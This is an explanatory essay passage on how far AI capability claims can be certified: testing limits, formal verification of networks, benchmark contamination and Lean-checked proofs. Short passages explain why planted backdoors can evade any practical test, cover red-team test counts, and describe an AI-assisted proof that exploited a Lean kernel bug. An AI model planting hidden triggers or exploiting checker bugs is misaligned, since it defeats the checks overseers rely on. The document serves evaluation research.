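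Results from a half-and-half test can therefore support conclusions about firms with a different mix, so a score is less tied to its test distribution than sceptics suggest. But the evaluator has to know how common each kind of form is in each environment, and the test has to include every kind. If next year's tax law introduces a new form, no weighting of this year's results can account for it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk from agents that carry out tasks in many steps, similarly warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that people may mistake them for unconditional claims about safety.

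A certificate also needs a gap between the success rate that should pass and the rate that should fail. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) sets a target success rate and a lower baseline, and does not require the test to decide about systems that fall between them. With a target of 95% and a baseline of 90%, about 300 random items keep the chance of failing a system at the target, and of passing one at the baseline, near 5% each. If the baseline is 94%, the test needs about 5,600 items to keep the same error rates.

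### Failures that tests can miss

Exact claims are much harder to certify. Take the claim that a system correctly adds every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. Each number has 2^20 possible values, so there are 2^40 pairs, or about 1.1 trillion. Imagine one system that gets every pair right, and a second that does the same except when the first number is 700,001 and the second is from 5,000 to 7,000. The second system fails on 2,001 pairs, but the two systems give the same answers on any test that includes none of them.

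Wu and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. An evaluator faces a system that either succeeds or fails on each input of n binary digits, and has to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. The evaluator can make T queries, choosing them in any way. No evaluator can be right with probability at least 2/3 for every such system if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

With n = 40 and M = 1,000, the limit is 2^38/2,001, or about 137 million queries. Even that many queries cannot reliably distinguish a system with no failures from one with 2,001 failures.

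The proof uses a coin toss to choose between two systems. One never fails, and the other fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. The block is so small that T queries have at most a 1/4 chance of hitting it. If they miss, the evaluator sees no failures and has to give the same estimate as for the perfect system. If that estimate is M or less, it is wrong whenever the block exists and the queries miss it, which happens with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the estimate is higher than M, it is wrong whenever the system is perfect, which happens with probability 1/2. Both probabilities exceed the 1/3 chance of error that the theorem allows.

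Knowing that the system is simple does not help, because the flawed system is only slightly more complex than the perfect one. Checking whether an input falls inside a block takes only two comparisons. Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for logical circuits of limited size, and they expect similar results for neural networks.

The theorem does not show that any real system has such a block. An evaluator may have good reason to think that ordinary training would not produce one, but very little of that reason comes from the test results. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of system equally likely would still have to give the flawed kind a probability of about 43% after 137 million correct answers. Hidden blocks are more plausible if somebody might have planted them, as with a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave.

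### Average claims and worst-case claims

The 2,001 failures amount to about two in every billion pairs, so the flawed system's average performance is nearly perfect, and random testing can certify that. If a system's failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent random tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

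p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three. If 300 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The limit falls to about 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure, and to about 22 in a billion after 137 million. That is excellent evidence of average performance, but 24,000 pairs could still fail.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The formula (1 − p)^n also gives the chance of certifying a system that should have failed. A system that misbehaves once in 1,000 tries has a 61% chance of passing 500 tests without an incident. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 tests.

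Whether an average is enough depends on who chooses the inputs. If pairs of numbers arrived at random, a service doing a hundred million additions a day would hit one of the 2,001 bad pairs about once every five or six days. But a customer whose account balance was 700,001 might hit them far more often, and an attacker who discovered the block could trigger a failure every time. The rule of three covers neither case, because neither person draws inputs at random from the test distribution.

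The theorem therefore matters more for some capability claims than for others. People who say that a system can add usually allow for an occasional mistake, so a high average score supports their claim. But a single leak disproves the claim that a system never reveals private data, and some users may be trying to cause one. No practical number of random tests can establish that claim, even if the system passes them all.

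### How structure makes certification easier

Exact claims are easier to certify when the evaluator knows something about how the system could fail. For example, an evaluator who knew that any failures would form a single block of 2,001 consecutive pairs could test every 2,001st pair and be certain to find the block. This would take about 550 million tests instead of 1.1 trillion.

Wu and colleagues mention a case where a few tests are enough. A parity function determines whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a binary string is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, because at least one position affects one function's output but not the other's. Flipping the digit at that position changes only one of the two outputs, so the functions match on exactly one string in each pair that differs only in that digit.

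Suppose the evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function and wants to check that it is the right one. A wrong parity function has a 50% chance of passing each random test, and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty. Twenty tests can certify correctness on every possible string, but only because the evaluator already knew that the system computed a parity function. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model's success or failure on some inputs relates to its performance on others, although evidence about its internal mechanisms could supply some.

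### Proving claims about the network itself

The impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only the system's answers. An evaluator who also has a neural network's weights can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many inputs without testing each one. This method, called formal verification, requires specifying a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set.

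The leading tools calculate limits on what each layer of the network can produce. If a number between 1 and 2 enters a unit that doubles it and subtracts 1, the result must lie between 1 and 3. The tool carries these limits forward through the network, and if everything within the final limits meets the condition, it has proved the claim. The limits are often too loose to prove the claim. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a tool that treats the two parts of x − x separately will calculate a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. When that happens, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates limits for each one, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

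*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the progress of these tools. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A claim counts as settled if the tool proved it or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Kind of claim | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Outputs meet a condition when the five inputs lie in given ranges | 186 of 186 |
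| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds | 12 of 12 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to any pixels do not change the label | 123 of 200 |

A network's design, as well as its size, can make it hard to verify. Vision transformers share their basic design with language models, and the operations in that design are harder to bound than those in simpler networks. The comparison somewhat favors the larger network, because the transformer test excludes claims that an older method could prove easily.

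Most of the image claims are also narrow. A proof that small changes to one photograph will not change its label does not show that the network will recognise a different photograph. The control-system claims come much closer to certifying a capability because they cover every state the system could be in, but those networks have only two to six inputs.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one incorrect verdict in the competition's main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 of the transformer claims, but the test's designers had removed nearly all claims with known counterexamples, so the test could hardly detect false reports of proof. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very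 close to the boundary can depend on the machine.

Verification has not got nearly as far for language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies it one layer at a time to GPT-2 and to models with one to two billion parameters, because the tools do not yet scale to a full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works through several layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and certifies that parts of the model keep attending to the same word when the numbers representing the input change slightly. The changes are typically a few per cent of the distance to the nearest alternative word, so the guarantee does not cover replacing even one word. The guarantee for the deeper layers also relies partly on sampled estimates.

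*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists guarantees for larger models that cover filters placed around a model, distributions of prompts and records of an agent's actions. None of these proves anything about the network's worst-case behaviour. One of the strongest methods is BEAVER, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For a single prompt, it explores the model's possible responses, starting with the most probable, and passes each complete response to a checker. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 60%, the unacceptable ones have 25%, and the remaining 15% is unexplored. The true probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 60% and 75%. This gives a firm bound even on rare responses that sampling would probably miss, but only for that prompt. To draw conclusions about prompts in general, Wadhwa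 and colleagues still sample prompts at random.

### Why "can reason" is hard to prove

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. But proving that a model can reason would require a specification of reasoning. For addition, the specification is that the output must be a + b for every pair of numbers a and b in a given range. "Can reason" doesn't specify a set of inputs or a condition on the outputs. Harmfulness has the same problem, and Wadhwa and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only relative to the checker they chose.

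One test in the verification competition shows how a formal specification can differ from the everyday claim it is meant to capture. Its designers wanted to know whether small networks would recognise certain kinds of message, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, however the user worded it. They generated rewordings of each message, converted every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A tool then had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winning tool settled all 1,080 claims, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a box can leave out rewordings that nobody generated and include points that correspond to no sentence, so a proof about the box doesn't fully settle whether the network recognises a message however it is worded.

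Vague specifications also limit ordinary testing. *NL-PAC* (2026) shows that when instructions are ambiguous, some error can remain however many examples an evaluator collects, because more examples don't resolve the ambiguity. In an audit of a small language model acting as a judge, the guaranteed minimum error was about 8%.

Researchers could replace the claim that a model "can reason" with a more precise one, such as that it never draws an invalid conclusion from premises written in a particular logical notation. A verifier might one day prove that claim. Researchers would still have to show that it captures what people mean by reasoning, which is again the problem of construct validity, applied to a specification instead of test questions.

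## How can ability be told apart from resemblance to training data?

A model's results on a random sample of tax forms support conclusions about other forms only if the sampled forms resemble its training data no more than the rest do. Contamination is the clearest way this condition can fail, but test items can resemble training data to very different degrees.

### From exact copies to the same type of task

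GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, has a question about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer is 72, her total for the two months. If a model's training data contained this question word for word, or a paraphrase with the same numbers about a boy selling cakes, the model could recall 72. If the data contained only the same template with new numbers, such as 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May, the model would have to do the calculation but could copy the steps. If the data contained only other school word problems with worked solutions, the model would also have to work out which steps to take.

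Developers usually delete exact copies of test items from their training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions of the question, and synthetic examples, including ones distilled from another model's output. Each can lead a model to the answer even if it shares no long run of words with the test item.

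A model can also practise the same type of task without seeing any test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training "training on the test task", and they don't regard it as misconduct. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, researchers trained a classifier to recognise documents similar to benchmark questions, then kept only the highest-scoring 10% of the text for training.

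Whether a test item is new to a model is a matter of degree, because almost any school word problem resembles something in a training set of trillions of words. Evaluators can still ask how close the nearest training examples are to the item and how much of the score depends on them.

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for test items in the training data. Developers have typically searched for shared strings, such as a run of 13 words or 50 characters. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking first for exact matches, then near-duplicates, then overlap in meaning. That is a manageable number of comparisons, about five million pairs, but the full training data of a large model is too large to search this way.

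Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the usual searches miss. They examined all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the earlier training text for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. Using numerical representations of meaning, they retrieved the passages most similar to each test item. A language model then labeled a training example a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

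The MBPP figure is high partly because the exercises are ordinary. One of them is to flatten a nested list, which any programming course might cover. The same search also found that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, were in the fine-tuning data word for word, which is much harder to excuse. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

Outsiders can rarely run such a search. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) that most models have no public statistics on overlap and that nobody can measure it without the training data. An evaluator can instead test for recall by asking a model for details that the question doesn't supply, as researchers have done with SWE-bench Verified. However, this test is unlikely to reveal the effect of paraphrases.

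Finding an overlap also doesn't show how much it raised the score. In an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The contaminated model got only 40% of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition questions right, even though it had trained on each of them three times. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, so in this case a large amount of clean training raised scores more than training on the benchmark items did.

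### Fresh items

Evaluators who can't see the training data can write new items after training ends. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the two sets on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people solved the problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

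A gap between old and new items can be turned into a rough estimate of recall. Suppose a model scores 90% on public items and 80% on equally hard fresh ones. If it always answers recalled items correctly and gets 80% of the others right, the share it recalled, r, satisfies

0.9 = r + 0.8(1 − r),

so r = 0.5. The model recalled half of the public items, although its score was only 10 points higher, because it would have answered most of those items correctly anyway.

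This estimate depends heavily on the two sets being equally hard. If the fresh items are slightly harder, and the model would have scored 85% on the public items without any recall, then r is (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or one third. If it would have scored 90%, r is zero, and the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap. Matching the sets by how often people solve their items helps, but items that are hard for people aren't always hard for models, as the results on GPQA showed. The gap is also subject to chance. With 500 independent items in each set, its 95% interval runs from about 5.6 to 14.4 points.

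Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a way to look for contamination without writing matched items. They compared models' scores on AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025, with their scores on MATH-500, an older mathematics benchmark. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its questions, whereas any of the models could have trained on MATH-500. They fitted the equation

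logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after AIME, otherwise 0) + error,

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the later models had benefited from leaked questions, they should have done better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, which would make γ positive. Across 90 results, γ was positive but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of inflation, though a modest amount remains possible. The test would also miss contamination that raised both scores in step, and a positive γ could come from extra training on competition problems in general.

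Fresh test items soon stop being fresh because developers can train their next model on them. Open mathematical problems are an extreme case of freshness, since nobody has yet written a solution that could leak.

### Private items

Test items stay useful for longer if they are kept private. But outside researchers can't check a private test for mistakes, and evaluators who test a model on its developer's servers have to send the questions there. Even an item that stays completely secret can resemble the training data.

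Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 items from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of the first half. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on the first half, and by the same amount on the second half, which it had never seen. Training on text that was only similar to the benchmark did not have this effect. An evaluator who had kept the second half private would have found no gap between public and private items, and might have concluded that the model's new skill was general.

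The model did no better on TrueDetective, a related set of mysteries, so Spiesberger and colleagues call its improvement shallow generalization. This is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored about 28% on TrueDetective throughout, close to the 24% expected from guessing, and the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy on unseen MBPP items by 7 points and on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the model had apparently learned something about programming.

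Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic rate of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and mixed rewritten MuSR items into ordinary training data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

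### Rewriting the questions

Evaluators can also change existing test questions. GSM-Symbolic, the 2024 study that added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, also turned GSM8K questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models tended to do worse when only the numbers changed, which suggested that they relied partly on familiar versions of the questions.

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. For Natalia's clips, a language model first writes the solution as a formula, 48 + 48/2, and a program checks that it gives the known answer. The program then replaces 48 with 30 and 2 with 5, calculates the new answer, 36, and edits the text to match. A final check discards questions whose text and formula seem inconsistent. The researchers started with 1,885 GSM8K questions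 that one model, GPT-OSS, had answered correctly, and ended up with 732 rewritten ones.

They report that accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points but measured each fall from 100%, and only GPT-OSS had answered all the original questions correctly. The third column shows the highest scores the other two models could have had on the 1,885 questions, given their totals on the full set of 2,000.

| Model | Accuracy on all 2,000 originals | Possible accuracy on the 1,885 originals | Accuracy on the 732 rewritten questions |
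|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 100% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 81.9–88.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 80.2–86.3% | 74.2% |

If the 732 questions were typical of the 1,885, Gemma4 lost between 6 and 12 points rather than 26, and DeepSeek-R1 between 1 and 7 rather than 19. Even the drop measured for GPT-OSS is probably too large, since it may have answered some of the original questions correctly by luck and might not do so again. On two simpler public datasets, MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models got more than 96% of the rewritten questions right. Those datasets have also been public for years, so if the models had been reciting remembered answers, changing the numbers should have lowered their scores there too. The losses on GSM8K may have more to do with its longer problems, which give both the models and the program that rewrites the questions more chances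 to make mistakes.

Other rewrites don't change the answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered popular benchmarks with typos, misplaced spaces, stray quotation marks, added remarks and paraphrases. The following results are for the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and lowered GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Stray characters around the prompt lowered the score of the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, by almost 22 points. Paraphrases lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and all six open-weight models by about 1 point or less, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7.

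This pattern doesn't look much like memorisation. A model that depended on the exact wording of familiar questions should score lower after a complete paraphrase than after a few typos, but most of these models scored lower after the typos. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer, and a model that had trained on paraphrases would pass this test easily.

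A single alteration also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The stray quotation marks and blank lines disturbed the order most, so this may not conflict with Paul's finding that rankings survive paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes in ranking must be due to chance.

Some altered tests measure how models handle flawed information rather than whether they depend on resemblance to training data. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents with access to tools. It took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and made 12 altered versions of each task, in which some of the information was missing, irrelevant or false. The average success rate fell from 70.3% to 55.0% on one benchmark and from 25.0% to 18.4% on the other. Two models that both scored 64% on the original tasks fell to 54.1%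 and 36.4%. If an agent fails because a manual contains a false instruction, the failure shows that it relies on the manual, not that it memorised the original task. This matters a great deal to anyone deploying the agent, but it is a separate question from contamination.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the equal training that Hardt recommends to compare older and newer models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The newer models seemed to make better use of the same amount of computing power, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for training on the test task.

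The result can depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on four practice sets of 1,000 examples each, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. They propose practising on the test questions themselves, with the answer provided for only one. The model first trains on that question to learn what kind of response the test requires. It then attempts each of the other questions many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

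Wang and Heckel applied this method to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. After every model had the same practice, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Much of the gain from fine-tuning apparently came from familiarity with the tests, which the base model could pick up quickly.

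But practice may give a model new abilities as well as reveal those it already has. Wang and Heckel checked for this by letting models practise on half of the questions and testing them on the other half, where they did almost as well. That rules out memorised answers, but the MuSR experiment shows that a model can improve just as much on unseen questions by learning the type of question. Equal practice therefore gives a fairer comparison of what models could do after a little training, but someone who uses the base model without that training will still get the lower performance.

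### Consistency across repeats and variants

A model that has mastered an easy task should succeed every time, even when the details change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or visual details. The researchers kept 432 of the questions private.

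Each of 18 models attempted every question six times. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would get 16 attempts in a row right, four on each question in a family. If it answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked from the six were all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. This gives 1 for six correct attempts, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the family's score, so a single slip in 24 attempts cuts it to a third.

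The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Some drop was inevitable. If each attempt independently had a 97% chance of success, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did much better because their failures were concentrated in a few questions, some of which they got wrong on all six attempts.

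Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one question, so the models didn't seem to lack the underlying skill altogether. The originals were also no easier than the variants, whereas memorisation would have made them easier. Sometimes a variant was just harder. In one family of four questions that reviewers had approved as equivalent, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three questions accounted for 11 in total.

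Only about 8% of wrong answers showed direct signs of over-familiarity, where the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Errors in reading images made up 73%.

These figures cover only easy questions that passed a filter. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, and they kept variants by a similar rule. If one easy question in 50 would pass this filter, and a model answered all the others correctly, a 3% failure rate on the test would mean a 0.06% failure rate on easy questions overall. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the filtering, so bad luck during the selection can't have lowered their scores, but they may share the weaknesses of the earlier models.

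The human comparison is also incomplete. Four people answered each original question once, and the final test includes a family only if at least three of them got its original right. Even with this filter, they averaged 90.8% on those originals, below the five best models' scores on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to answer the same question more than once, so it is unclear how consistent a person would be.

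### People learn from examples too

Finding examples in the training data that resemble the test questions doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because models acquire their abilities from examples. Similarly, a student who passes an exam after working through past papers has still learned something, and nobody would cancel the result because the questions looked familiar.

Training that improves a model's ability should raise its scores on more than one test. A student who can answer only questions from past exam papers can pass without knowing the subject. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the first, chosen so that models score well above chance on it. If training raises both scores, as it did with the two programming benchmarks, the model has probably learned more than the format of one test.

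Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the bolder reply that developers can make generalisation less important by training on every common task. If nearly all user requests resemble something in the training data, shallow learning may serve users well. They accept this but want developers to say so openly, and they doubt that filling in between known examples is always as good as handling unfamiliar ones. Shallow learning may be enough for a particular job without amounting to the general ability, as with Kevin and his memorised vases.

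Testing for general ability requires controlling how much the test differs from the training. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience, tries to do this with 24 groups of tasks, each containing five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same business. The training tasks teach separate rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. If the training tasks demonstrated the whole procedure, an agent could succeed by copying it, and if they were unrelated to the test, an agent's failure to improve would not show that it was unable to learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies which parts of each test the training prepares an agent for and which parts are new. This controls only for what the agent learns during the exercise. The underlying model may already have been trained on similar tasks, and usually only its developer has the data to check.

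## What does a machine-checked result prove about the system that produced it?

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Such a problem also has no answer key, so evaluators need another way to check a proposed solution. In mathematics, a computer program can check the proof, and in 2026 such programs accepted AI-written proofs of major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis. This kind of check verifies an output very thoroughly but shows much less about the system that produced it.

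### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked down to the basic rules of logic, nearly always by a computer rather than a person. Programs that do this are called proof assistants, and mathematicians mostly use one named Lean.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first write the claim in Lean's programming language, where "even" means "twice some whole number". They then write a proof that takes two even numbers, 2j and 2k, and uses the distributive law to show that their sum is 2(j + k), which is twice the whole number j + k. A small program called the kernel checks that the law is already a theorem, that it applies here, and that the result is what the claim requires. Longer proofs work the same way and can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared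 library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems.

People usually rely on helper programs to fill in the routine steps of a proof. The Lean Language Reference explains that the kernel checks only the finished proof, so a bug in a helper program cannot make a false theorem pass. A mistake by a language model that writes a proof cannot do so either. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or how many drafts failed, so its result is trustworthy but gives no information about the author.

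### What a reader still has to trust

Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, but it was invalid because it exploited a flaw in the kernel. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Rechecking proofs with independently written kernels reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the flaw, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) records that testing with AI then exposed three more problems in Lean's kernel, which the developers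 fixed by September.

These bugs prompted Joachim Breitner to write con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements it assumes. Lean has three standard ones, which mathematicians regard as harmless. One of them lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. Authors can add more axioms, so a dishonest author could assume the theorem itself and "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes this trick and any steps the author left blank.

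The hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog about formal mathematics, gives an incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. This mistake is fairly safe because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. With n = 0 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would mean only that 1 + 1 is not 1, and Lean would accept a proof at once.

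Some statements are far longer than this. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, now has an AI-generated Lean proof. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. OpenAI published a large set of AI-written papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

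### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are well understood. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The people who maintain Lean's tools and library certified it as correct a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table shows how they and other mathematicians dealt with each thing that could have gone wrong.

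| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two programs compared it with the theorem proved | Exact match |
| The proof has missing or broken parts | Dozens of people compiled all the files | No errors |
| The proof assumes something extra | Lean listed every axiom used | Only the three standard axioms |
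| A bug in the kernel let an error through | Several independently written checkers examined the whole proof | All accepted it |

The formal statement is short and was public before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on it in July 2025, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a more convenient version. The checks were also quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that nanoda took 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and found no errors. Five days after the first release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels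 accepted this version too.

The theorem is therefore about as certain as anything in mathematics, although people are still working out why it is true. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove outright.

### What the proof shows about Claude

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude cannot have recalled a proof from its training data. The data could still have contained parts of the argument, and Rubinstein's guide lists published results that the proof uses. Human mathematicians also build on published results.

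The argument is weaker for obscure problems, because "open" may mean only that nobody compiling the list knew of a solution. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has separately dated notes on the status of only 148 of its entries and warns that it is not a fresh review of the literature.

Lean accepts old proofs as readily as new ones, so only the history of a problem can rule out the possibility that a system recalled a known proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales says took 11 days to generate and runs to 13 million lines. This was a huge feat of translation, but mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would look much the same but would be evidence of a different ability.

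The checks also don't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So the success belongs to a strong mathematician and a model working together. Perhaps most users with the same model would have failed, or perhaps Claude needed only a little guidance at the start. The four criteria for certification concern the code, so the results would have been the same in either case.

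### A counterexample anyone can check

Some results are so easy to verify that they don't need a proof assistant. One is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in 2026 with the AI model Fable. According to the conjecture, if a map made of polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map undoes it. The determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

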